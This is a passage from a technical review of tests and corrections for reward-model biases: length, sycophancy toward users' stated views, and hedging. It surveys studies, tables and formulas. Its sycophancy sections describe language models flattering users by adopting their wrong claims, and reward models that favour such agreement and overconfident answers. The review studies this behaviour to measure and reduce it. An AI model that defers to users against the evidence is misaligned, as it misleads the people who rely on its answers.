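In a smaller, single-run test on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 500 selected hotel ties gave 62.6% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 27.2% for 500 random ties. Neither task was about length, and both used edits that preserved quality exactly or almost exactly. It is much harder to pad or trim real answers without changing their quality.

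Selecting the ties with the largest margins could make that problem worse. Suppose a rewrite accidentally drops a necessary warning, and the pair still enters the pool as a tie. A policy that detects the missing warning will give the pair a large margin, so selection will favour such false ties, and training on them will teach the policy to ignore the warning. On natural data, someone should therefore read the selected ties, which takes less time than reading the whole pool.

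### Removing a direction from the representation

Adding pairs requires training a new reward model. Fein and colleagues' linear probe, which reduced the within-prompt correlation with length in the earlier re-test, edits an existing reward model and needs only a few hundred examples.

A reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and typically computes the reward from it as a weighted sum, w · h. To find the direction associated with length, Fein and colleagues take the average hidden state of verbose correct answers and subtract the average hidden state of concise correct answers to the same questions. Scaling the difference to length one gives the probe p. They then remove the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

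h_null = h − α (p · h) p.

For length, the constant α is 1, which completely removes the component along the length probe from the reward model's representation. For several features, the method makes the probes perpendicular to one another and subtracts the component along each in turn.

When the reward is a weighted sum of the hidden state, this edit gives the verbose and concise answers in the data used to build the probe the same average reward. The two groups' average hidden states differ only along p, and the edit removes that difference. But individual rewards can still depend on padding, because opposite effects can cancel in the average. Suppose padding moves the hidden state in one direction on open-ended questions, which raises the reward by 1, and in another direction on factual questions, which lowers it by 1. If half of the pairs come from each kind, the average movement has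 no effect on the reward, so removing it leaves every reward unchanged and still dependent on padding.

A similar problem arises if the hidden state follows a curve as answers get longer. The edit gives the concise and verbose groups, whose answers averaged 171 and 477 words on GSM8K, the same average reward, but a 300-word answer could still score higher than either group's average.

On GSM8K itself, the probe worked well. The table gives the share of problems on which the reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one:

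| Before → after the edit | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Allen | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |

The gap between the two columns shrank for every model, whether the original bias favoured verbose answers or penalized them. Once the edit removed the credit for verbosity, DeBERTa did slightly worse than chance, which shows that the reward model had learned little else.

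On RewardBench2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior because the loss is reliably smaller than five points, but five points is about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. None of the five models lost more than 2.2 points.

The pooled correlation would have been misleading. On RewardBench2, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa. It rose for the four newer models (from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen model, for example), even though the matched answers show that they had become less dependent on verbosity. Removing a penalty on verbosity makes the correlation more positive. A developer working to the weaker standard would have rejected the edit for those four models.

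However, a single direction may not capture all the information about length. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell verbose answers from concise ones, removed the direction each one used, and trained new classifiers on what remained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first classifiers scored 0.84 to 1.00. The second scored 0.51 for the Allen model, but 0.66 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The smaller Skywork model still had plenty of information about length that could affect the reward.

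One response is to remove more directions. *HARVE* (2026) finds several directions that separate good responses from ones that exploit known weaknesses of reward models, then removes them from the weights w instead of the hidden state. For a weighted sum, removing a direction from either gives the same reward. On a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns of exploitation, the edit improved results across eight reward models while preserving general accuracy. *HARVE* concludes that several directions describe such exploitation better than isolated surface cues do. But removing each additional direction risks losing something useful, so separate tests of quality become more important.

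### Setting neurons to a constant

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons throughout the network. For each of five features (length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text), they find the neurons whose activity has the strongest positive and negative rank correlations with the feature over 500 examples. Whenever the reward model scores a response, they replace each of those neurons' activity with that neuron's median, so the neurons no longer vary and can't transmit differences in, for example, length.

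The aim matches the stronger standard, since it is to estimate what the rewards would be if two responses were the same in all five features. But the method selects neurons by a pooled correlation, which can pick out neurons that respond to a prompt's topic or difficulty and miss those whose response to length changes from one prompt to the next. Length can also affect the reward through neurons that the method doesn't select.

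The measured effect on dependence was small. In RM-Bench's Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard ones the incorrect answer does:

| Easy accuracy / Hard accuracy | Uncorrected | Neuron edit | Huang and colleagues' calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 86.7% / 45.7% | 86.2% / 47.6% | 69.5% / 67.0% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion parameters | 88.4% / 49.8% | 89.0% / 49.0% | 59.6% / 80.1% |

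The neuron edit narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 41 points to 39 for GRM and widened it slightly for FsfairX, perhaps because it changed 1.7% of GRM's neurons but less than 0.1% of FsfairX's. Calibration nearly closed the gap for GRM and reversed it for FsfairX, which then favoured plain answers.

Shinoda and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't lower accuracy on Easy comparisons. By the stronger standard, some loss there is a sign of success, because style no longer helps the model. If Easy accuracy doesn't fall and Hard accuracy barely improves, that suggests the model still uses the shortcut.

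Editing GRM did produce better training data. A Llama policy trained with DPO on the edited model's choices had a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 50.1%, compared with 47.5% for a policy trained on the unedited model's choices, and the two policies' answers were almost the same length. In another experiment with a Gemma policy, the edit shortened answers by about 2% when the reward came from GRM and hardly at all when it came from FsfairX. The edit seems to improve the reward, but not mainly by removing its dependence on length.

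### Edits and features outside the training data

Several of these corrections passed tests that closely resemble the data used to build them. The held-out hotel ties replace the same seven details as the training ties, and the held-out emoji ties remove the same blue diamond. One model, following a single instruction to add explanation and context, wrote both the verbose GSM8K answers used to build the probe and those used to test it. A good result on such a test may mean only that the model now ignores that particular edit. A policy trained to ignore blue diamonds could still favor red hearts, and a reward model that ignores repeated sentences could still reward irrelevant background facts.

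There is some evidence that the choice of examples matters. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built a new probe from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt, instead of reusing the one from GSM8K. Unedited long and short answers usually differ in content, so the new probe likely removes some credit for information as well as length.

A better test would use ties that differ from the training ties in the type of edit, who wrote it and the topic. If the training ties pad answers by repeating points, the test ties could add wordy transitions, be written by people instead of a language model, and cover new topics. A low squared margin on those pairs would be much better evidence that the model has stopped responding to length itself.

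Ties, probes and neuron edits also need someone to name the feature first. Neutral pairs from other prompts avoid this, but they also penalize useful preferences. One could instead collect pairs of ordinary responses that careful readers judge equally good, without asking the readers how the responses differ. A large margin on such a pair would point to a feature that nobody had listed, or to a real difference in quality that the readers had missed. Moya and colleagues describe building such a pool for unknown features as an open problem, though their selection rules could use one.

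## Testing for sycophancy: agreement when the user is right and when the user is wrong

Length is a property of the answer alone, but sycophancy also depends on the prompt. A policy is sycophantic if its answer changes in response to a user's stated view that carries no evidence. A user who writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney" gives the model no new evidence about the capital, so the answer should stay the same.

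The level here is the agreement rate, the share of answers that match the user's view. The model's dependence on that view is how much its answers change because the user stated it. Researchers call agreement with a correct view progressive sycophancy and agreement with an incorrect view regressive sycophancy. Neither rate measures dependence by itself, since the model may have given the same answer even if the user had not stated a view.

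### Two models that agree half of the time

Suppose users state a view on two-option questions about history and medicine, and are right half of the time. Models A and B both answer 70% of the questions correctly when nobody states a view. Model A ignores the user, so it agrees with 70% of right views and 30% of wrong ones. Model B does not:

| | Model A, both topics | Model B, history | Model B, medicine | Model B, average |
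|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the user is right | 70% | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Agreement when the user is wrong | 30% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Average agreement | 50% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Accuracy with a right view minus accuracy with a wrong view | 0 | +55 points | −55 points | 0 |

The two models have the same average agreement rate, and both agree with 70% of right views and 30% of wrong ones on average. Only the breakdown by topic shows how Model B's accuracy depends on the user's view. On history, its accuracy falls 30 points when the user states a wrong view. On medicine, where it tends to contradict the user, its accuracy falls 25 points when the user states a right view.

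A uniform penalty on agreement could produce Model B. If a policy agreed too readily with users about history and ignored their opinions about medicine, the penalty could lower average agreement to 50% but make the policy contradict users about medicine. The uniform penalty per token had a similar effect on length.

On two-option questions, the last row of the table equals the sum of the two agreement rates minus 100%. When users are right half of the time, the average agreement rate therefore differs from 50% by exactly half of the effect, so within one topic it is a fair measure of dependence. It is not a fair measure when users are right more or less often than that. For example, if users are right 80% of the time, Model A agrees with them 62% of the time, even though their opinions still don't affect its answers.

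### The same question with no view, a right view and a wrong view

A direct test asks each question three times: with no view, with the user stating the right option, and with the user stating a wrong option that the tester picked in advance. The two effects are

right view: P(right option | right view) − P(right option | no view)

wrong view: P(chosen wrong option | wrong view) − P(chosen wrong option | no view).

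The baseline is how often the model picks the same option when the user states no view, and it depends on the number of options. On four-option questions, a model that is right 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly picks any particular wrong option 10% of the time. If it agrees with 30% of users' wrong views, stating those views has raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

A policy meets the stronger standard if both effects are close to zero on every topic that matters. As with length, an average over questions should use squared effects.

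A useful control is a sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that "One of the listed options is X" had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer was X. Part of what looks like deference may therefore be a response to the mention itself.

For a reward model, the test needs one more subtraction, because only the gap between two answers' scores affects training. Let a be the answer that agrees with the user, b an answer that doesn't, x the plain question and x_v the question with the view. The dependence is

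D = [r(x_v, a) − r(x_v, b)] − [r(x, a) − r(x, b)].

At the exact optimum of RLHF, stating the view multiplies the odds of a over b by exp(D/β), in addition to any effect the view already had on the reference policy. If the reward model has D = 0, the policy is therefore exactly as sycophantic as it was before training.

### Reward models that follow the user

Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy in the five reward models from their verbosity experiments, using multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right option highest when no user stated a view. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the user's view would then agree with every right view and no wrong ones.

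| | Agreement with wrong views (regressive) | Agreement with right views (progressive) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 59.8% |
| Allen | 58.3% | 99.6% | 79.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 60.1% |

DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-8B have almost the same average, but DeBERTa agrees with users about equally often whether they are right or wrong, while Skywork-Qwen-8B usually doesn't agree when they are wrong. The Allen model has the best result when the user is right, but a user's wrong view reverses its judgement on more than half of the questions.

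Oddly, when the user stated the right answer, DeBERTa stopped preferring that answer on 40% of the questions it had previously got right. It is a weak model, so it may have got many of those questions right by luck, and almost any added sentence might have changed its choice. The neutral mention described above would show how much of each figure comes from the user's view.

Fein and colleagues then tried the linear edit that had worked for length, this time deleting the direction that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. To see whether the edit also reduced helpful agreement, they counted how often a user's correct view led the reward model to the right answer on questions it got wrong unaided. Across five reward models and four benchmarks, the edit reduced agreement with wrong views in 17 of 20 cases, and in all 17 it also reduced helpful agreement. They conclude that agreement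 with the user lies along the same direction as useful signals.

Losing helpful agreement is a failure if the user's view carries evidence about the right answer. If it carries none, a reward model that was wrong without the view should still be wrong with it, so agreement with both right and wrong views should fall to zero. Judged that way, the edit produced a large reduction in Skywork-Qwen-8B's dependence on the user's view on the BigBench questions, where agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0% for wrong views and from 57.0% to 16.8% for right ones. The Allen model's results on school maths are bad whether or not the view carries evidence, since agreement with wrong views rose from 75.6% to 88.7% while helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

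### Tests that use a fixed phrase

The papers on DIR and CausalRM, two of the training methods described earlier, also include sycophancy tests. Both tests add a stock phrase to the responses without changing the user's view.

To test DIR, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* added "Yes, you are right." to one response in some of the training pairs, usually the chosen one. It then compared the reward model's accuracy on natural responses with its accuracy when the rejected response began with the phrase. A reward model that ignored the phrase would be equally accurate in both cases.

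| Training pairs with the phrase | Phrase on the chosen response | Standard reward model, natural → phrase added | DIR, natural → phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% of the time | 84.4% → 82.6% | 87.4% → 88.6% |
| 80% | 70% of the time | 86.4% → 79.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |
| 40% | 30% of the time | 86.0% → 88.9% | 87.4% → 93.9% |

When the phrase usually marked the better response, DIR removed most of the standard model's dependence on it. In the last row, where the phrase usually marked the worse response, DIR's accuracy rose by 6.5 points when the phrase appeared on rejected answers, compared with 2.9 for the standard model. DIR had probably learned to penalize the phrase. The paper counts high accuracy on these altered pairs as robustness, but a model that penalizes the phrase still depends on it.

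*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tested CausalRM with the prefix "Sure, here is the response:", which doesn't express agreement with anything. The prefix appeared on 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones during training, and at random on 30% of both during testing. Compared with training on clean data, CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy on the original test sets and 1.1 on new ones, while a standard reward model lost 11.4 and 5.8.

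These are good results on resistance to a planted phrase, but they provide little evidence about sycophancy. An answer can adopt the user's mistake without any such phrase, and a reward model that ignores the phrase can still score that answer higher than a correct one.

### How firmly a policy held its answer

Most studies of policies report how often a wrong view changes a right answer. Yao and colleagues point out that this rate combines the influence of the view with the model's confidence before it saw the view. They separate the two using the probabilities a model gives to the option letters. The gap is the log of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the option the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks the gap:

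push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it.

The answer switches to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2. A model that gives its own answer 50% probability and the suggested option 20% has a gap of 0.9, so it switches. A model that gives them 90% and 5% has a gap of 2.9, so it doesn't, even though the suggestion influenced it just as much.

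Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up two to twenty times larger. When a question came with a wrong suggestion, the post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models, even though the suggestions pushed them at least as hard. A developer could easily mistake these less frequent changes for a reduction in sycophancy, but the larger leads make a model resist valid corrections just as much as bad suggestions.

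The base models already responded to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. In three of the families, the user's opinion shifted the base model's answers about one unit more than a neutral mention did, and post-training increased that gap to between two and four units. In the Llama-3.1 family the gap hardly changed. Correcting the reward can at best prevent the increase, since the policy inherits the rest of the effect from its reference model.

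The results were different when the researchers challenged a model after it had answered correctly, replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models they could measure mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly. A reply that named a wrong option had a larger effect. Post-trained models adopted that option on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came with the original question. A test that states the user's view only in the first message will miss much of this effect.

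Multiple-choice tests also miss an answer that softens without changing sides. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure that in ordinary prose. Language models judge, as a probability, how strongly each prompt and each reply supports a factual claim. For each of 349 claims, the researchers fit a line

log-odds of the reply = intercept + slope × log-odds of the prompt,

and the score is the average slope times 100. With a score of 20, a user who goes from undecided to 90% sure moves an undecided reply to about 61%. Among current flagship models, scores in conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the range was 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. The researchers kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered, so the higher scores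 are not just a sign of models following instructions.

The score measures an effect, so it is much more informative than an agreement rate. Fitting each claim separately also stops differences between claims from distorting the score, as the within-prompt correlation does for length. But the score is a signed average, so Model B would score about zero if the opposite slopes for its two topics were equal in size. Some cancellation may also have occurred in the validation results. Two language models wrote the prompts, and every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's conversational prompts than on the other's. Claude Fable 5's score near zero therefore probably combines a positive score on one set with a negative score on the other. Publishing the average squared slope, corrected for noise, would show how much dependence cancels out in the signed average.

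### When the user's view is evidence

Zero dependence on the user's view is the right target only if that view carries no information that the model lacks. Suppose a model gives the first of two options a 70% chance, and the user favours the second. If users like this one are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, Bayes' rule changes the odds on the first option from 7:3 to 7:12. The model should lower its probability for the first option to 37% and switch to the second. If such users are right 60% of the time, the first option's probability falls to 61%, so the model should keep its answer with less confidence. If they are right half of the time, the model should change neither its answer nor its confidence.

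Test designers can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing questions carefully. Botas and colleagues picked claims on which users are very unlikely to know something a model doesn't, and dropped prompts that contained new evidence. On other questions, the user's word should count heavily. Someone who describes their own symptoms is supplying facts, and someone who says they dislike coriander has given enough reason to leave it out of their dinner.

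A model's update should be judged by the evidence available when it answered, not by whether the answer was correct, because good evidence sometimes points the wrong way. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) use this standard in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave four commercial models questions together with a claim that a wrong option was correct, and varied who made the claim. The models adopted the claim far more often from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference to the user's influence. This suggests that factual sycophancy comes more from giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence than from trying to please the user.

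The weight models give to a suggestion still poorly matches the evidence it provides. Yao and colleagues included a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". On a four-option question, such a person's choice is a reason to pick something else. Yet no suggestion in the experiments, including this stranger's, moved any model away from the suggested option.

A low agreement rate can also mean that a model rarely changes its answer for anyone. In a comparison by Shapira and colleagues that included both right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from trustworthy sources, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also distinguishes less between a user's guess and a reliable source. Firmer initial answers might explain the difference between the models, but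 not the effect of instructions against sycophancy within each model. Those instructions reduced the influence of users and reliable sources together, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two reductions.

Experiments on the weights of two open models support the same conclusion. Shapira and colleagues selected 1,000 weights out of billions, using only examples of deference to users, and set them to zero. This made the models less sycophantic on new questions and wordings, with little loss on general benchmarks, but also less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Tests of a correction for sycophancy should therefore include a fourth version of each question, in which the user or another source supplies real evidence and the answer ought to change.

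### Consistency training and overcorrection

Consistency training directly targets a model's dependence on the user's opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, record a model's answer to a plain question, then add a user's opinion to the question and train the model to give the same answer. This method, bias-augmented consistency training, needs no correctness labels because the target is the model's own original answer. A second method trains the model's internal activations to match on the part of the prompt that both versions share.

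To check that matching activations could work, the researchers copied the activations for the plain question into a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model while it processed the version with the user's opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Both training methods also reduced sycophancy in Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on the answers did not lower accuracy on plain questions, and raised it slightly in two of the larger models.

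The target is right for the stronger standard when the user's view carries no evidence. But in the training pairs, the user always prefers an incorrect option. With four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, the target answer matches the user's option in only about 10% of pairs, compared with 25% if the user's option were random. A model can therefore predict the target better by avoiding the user's option, especially on questions where it is unsure. The sycophancy test also uses only wrong views, so Model B would get a perfect score on medicine, where it never agrees with a wrong view but often rejects a right one. Drawing the user's option at random in training and adding right views to the test would address both problems with little extra work.

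Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, note that earlier methods often overcorrected, leading models to reject users' correct statements and stubbornly defend wrong answers. They instead reward reasoning steps that reduce the model's uncertainty about the correct answer.

The best measurements of the trade-off come from Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They count how often a model drops a right answer when the user merely objects, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after seeing a note with supporting evidence. They trained four open models with DPO on four datasets. Training only against yielding to objections reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model less responsive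 to evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model yielded 33 points less often but accepted evidence about 50 points less often. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which yielded the least before training and yielded more afterward.

Ma and colleagues also trained on both goals together, using examples of keeping a right answer under pressure and of changing a wrong one in response to evidence. This failed to improve both on 7 of the 16 combinations, but the gains were large on the others. On questions about obscure people and works, for example, the same Llama model yielded 47 points less often. It also corrected its mistakes 14 points more often when it saw a reference note, and 20 points more often when the user presented the note's content as their own claim.

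## Testing for hedging and formatting

A model should have no dependence on length or on opinions that carry no evidence, but hedging and formatting can help the reader. A model that writes "probably" when it is unsure gives useful information, so hedges should become more common as the chance of being right falls. Formatting is useful when it makes an answer easier to follow. A test of either feature has to check whether the model uses it in the right places.

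### Two models that hedge equally often

Suppose models C and D each answer 1,000 questions, get 700 right and hedge on 200 of their answers. Model C hedges at random, while model D hedges mostly on the answers it gets wrong.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers with a hedge | 20% | 20% |
| Share of wrong answers with a hedge | 20% | 60% |
| Share of right answers with a hedge | 20% | 3% |
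| Accuracy of answers with a hedge | 70% | 10% |
| Accuracy of answers without one | 70% | 85% |

Models C and D hedge at the same rate, but hedging is informative only in Model D, where a hedged answer is probably wrong. A developer who raised an overconfident model's hedging rate to a target of 20% could end up with either kind of model.

Real models fall between the two, somewhat closer to Model C. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form with its subject missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about "this chief". The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, or about 17% overall. If they had hedged at random, 44% of the hedged answers would have been wrong. In fact 64% were, so the hedges carried some information, but three-quarters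 of the wrong answers had no hedge.

The study also reports a single measure of how well wording separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored 0.56.

When a question lacked its subject, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% on complete questions. Yet they hedged on 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. The two raters also often disagreed about what counted as a hedge until they reread the definitions and scored the answers again, so the hedging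 percentages may be imprecise.

### The order a reward model should follow

Fein and colleagues set out how a reward model that is capable of a task should score four versions of an answer:

r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

A hedge should lower the reward of a right answer and raise the reward of a wrong one. A reward model that ignored hedges would give an answer the same reward with or without the hedge. This would satisfy the requirement only if ties were allowed, and it would give the policy no reason to express doubt.

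The order also leaves open how large the two effects should be, and their sizes determine when a policy learns to hedge. Let a be the cost of hedging a right answer and b the gain from hedging a wrong one. A policy usually can't tell which of its answers are right, so it learns from the average over similar questions. If it is right on a share c of them, hedging changes its average reward by

(1 − c) · b − c · a,

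which is positive when c < b/(a + b). If a and b are equal, hedging pays only when the policy is less than 50% likely to be right. To encourage hedging below 80%, b has to be four times a. And if b is negative, because the reward model dislikes hedges even on wrong answers, hedging never pays, however unsure the policy is.

### Reward models that penalize doubt

b is negative in many reward models. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to responses from RewardBench. They then compared versions of the same response with high (7 to 10) and low (0 to 3) stated confidence. The reward models consistently preferred high stated confidence, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. The two versions are almost the same length, so length can't explain the result.

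The same paper compares two models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, to their versions from before preference training. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the earlier versions gave a range of confidence levels, while the trained versions gave mostly high ones. Training on such a reward would produce this pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Language models that judge answers have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds expressions of certainty or uncertainty to the answers being judged. All the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for both, and more heavily for uncertainty. A leaderboard that uses such judges will penalize Model D's useful hedges as well as Model C's useless ones.

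Fein and colleagues measured the penalty for uncertainty expressed in words instead of numbers. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", using the same five reward models and four benchmarks as in their sycophancy test. When only the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. On school maths, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

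They then removed the direction in the hidden state that separates hedged from direct answers, using the same method as for length. The table gives results before and after the removal, averaged over the four benchmarks. The last two rows show how often the reward model preferred the direct version of the right answer to the hedged version.

| Before → after the edit | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Allen | Skywork-Llama-8B |
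|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge, in points | 9.4 → −3.6 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| Direct version preferred, on questions the reward model gets right | 70% → 59% | 99% → 63% | 97% → 68% | 95% → 72% | 98% → 65% |
| Direct version preferred, on questions it gets wrong | 54% → 40% | 91% → 39% | 92% → 48% | 74% → 33% | 94% → 39% |

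The edit nearly eliminated the average penalty, but that alone would meet only the weaker standard. The last two rows are more encouraging. Before the edit, the four newer reward models usually preferred the direct version whether or not they could identify the right answer. Afterwards, they preferred it mainly on questions they got right. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap between the two rows grew from 4 to 26 points. The large penalty on every hedge had apparently masked this smaller, sensible preference.

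The improvement wasn't uniform. On school maths, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the direct version on 61% of the questions it got wrong. The test also uses the same phrase that defined the direction. To check other wording, Fein and colleagues looked at 257 cases on RewardBench2 in which the edit changed a reward model's choice. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain (3.3 versus 2.4 on a ten-point scale). So the edit affects natural hedges, but these ratings don't measure whether the extra hedges were on the answers that needed them.

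### How much of the preference to remove

Stated confidence provides a sharper test. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then correlated that choice with whether the reward model could pick the right answer from the options. A good reward model would prefer "high" on the questions it gets right and "low" on the others. A model that always preferred "high" or ignored the labels would show no such correlation.

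This time the edit removed the directions associated with the three labels. Its strength α ranged from 0 (no edit) through 1 (complete removal) to 1.5, which reverses the original component's sign and halves its size.

| Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
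| Allen | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Complete removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the Allen model and Skywork-Llama-8B, which started out better calibrated. The directions seem to contain both a bias toward confident answers and some information about which answers are right. Removing them at half strength helped the Allen model, presumably because it removed more of the bias than of the information. No single strength suits all five models, and measuring the average preference for confidence wouldn't identify the best one. A developer needs questions with known answers to choose the strength, and a separate set to check it.

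Leng and colleagues instead train the dependence they want. For each preference pair, they create versions of both responses with high and low confidence scores, then fine-tune an existing reward model with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

This pushes a and b toward positive values but doesn't set their ratio. The loss also equates "chosen" with "right", so it rewards high confidence in the better response even when both responses in a pair are wrong. Leng and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only pairs whose responses differ clearly in score. After fine-tuning, the reward model preferred low confidence on rejected responses, and its judgements of responses without a confidence score barely changed.

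On GSM8K, a Llama-3-8B policy trained with this reward had an expected calibration error 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary PPO. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so the lower error is evidence about where the policy expresses doubt as well as how often.

Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during PPO:

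adjusted reward = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − running average) · (s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the score without the confidence statement and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Confidence raises the reward of answers that score above the running average and lowers it for the rest. But the average covers many prompts. If it stands at 1, and a question's right and wrong answers score 3 and 2, stating full confidence in the wrong answer raises its reward from 2 to 3. On a question whose answers score 0 and −1, full confidence in the right answer lowers its reward from 0 to −1. The policy may therefore learn to sound confident on the kinds of question that score well. This would help if harder questions happened to score lower, and the method did reduce calibration error in the experiments. Comparing each score with the average for its own prompt would remove the problem.

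### More than one kind of hedge

Reward models can respond to different expressions of uncertainty in opposite ways. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's preferences, then tested the proposals by rewriting responses. If a proposal is correct, adding the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's reward.

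This process produced six candidate biases from 50 response pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model. One favors firmer wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect". Another favors precise statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence", which can make an answer look well calibrated even when nothing supports the number. Fifty pairs are too few to establish how strong either bias is. But if both are real, a test using only vague hedges would show a penalty for uncertainty, a test using only percentages would show a bonus, and their average could be close to zero.

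He and colleagues also used these findings to retrain reward models. They rewrote rejected responses to include each candidate bias, left the chosen responses unchanged, and added the pairs to the training data. Retraining improved scores on a benchmark of reward exploitation for all three reward models. The Mistral-based model's average rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

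Putting a feature only in the losing responses creates an average bias against it. A small penalty on padding may do little harm, but the reward model could learn to penalize a stated confidence percentage even when it is accurate. A safer set of pairs would also include right answers with well-founded confidence statements among the winning responses.

### The same text with and without markup

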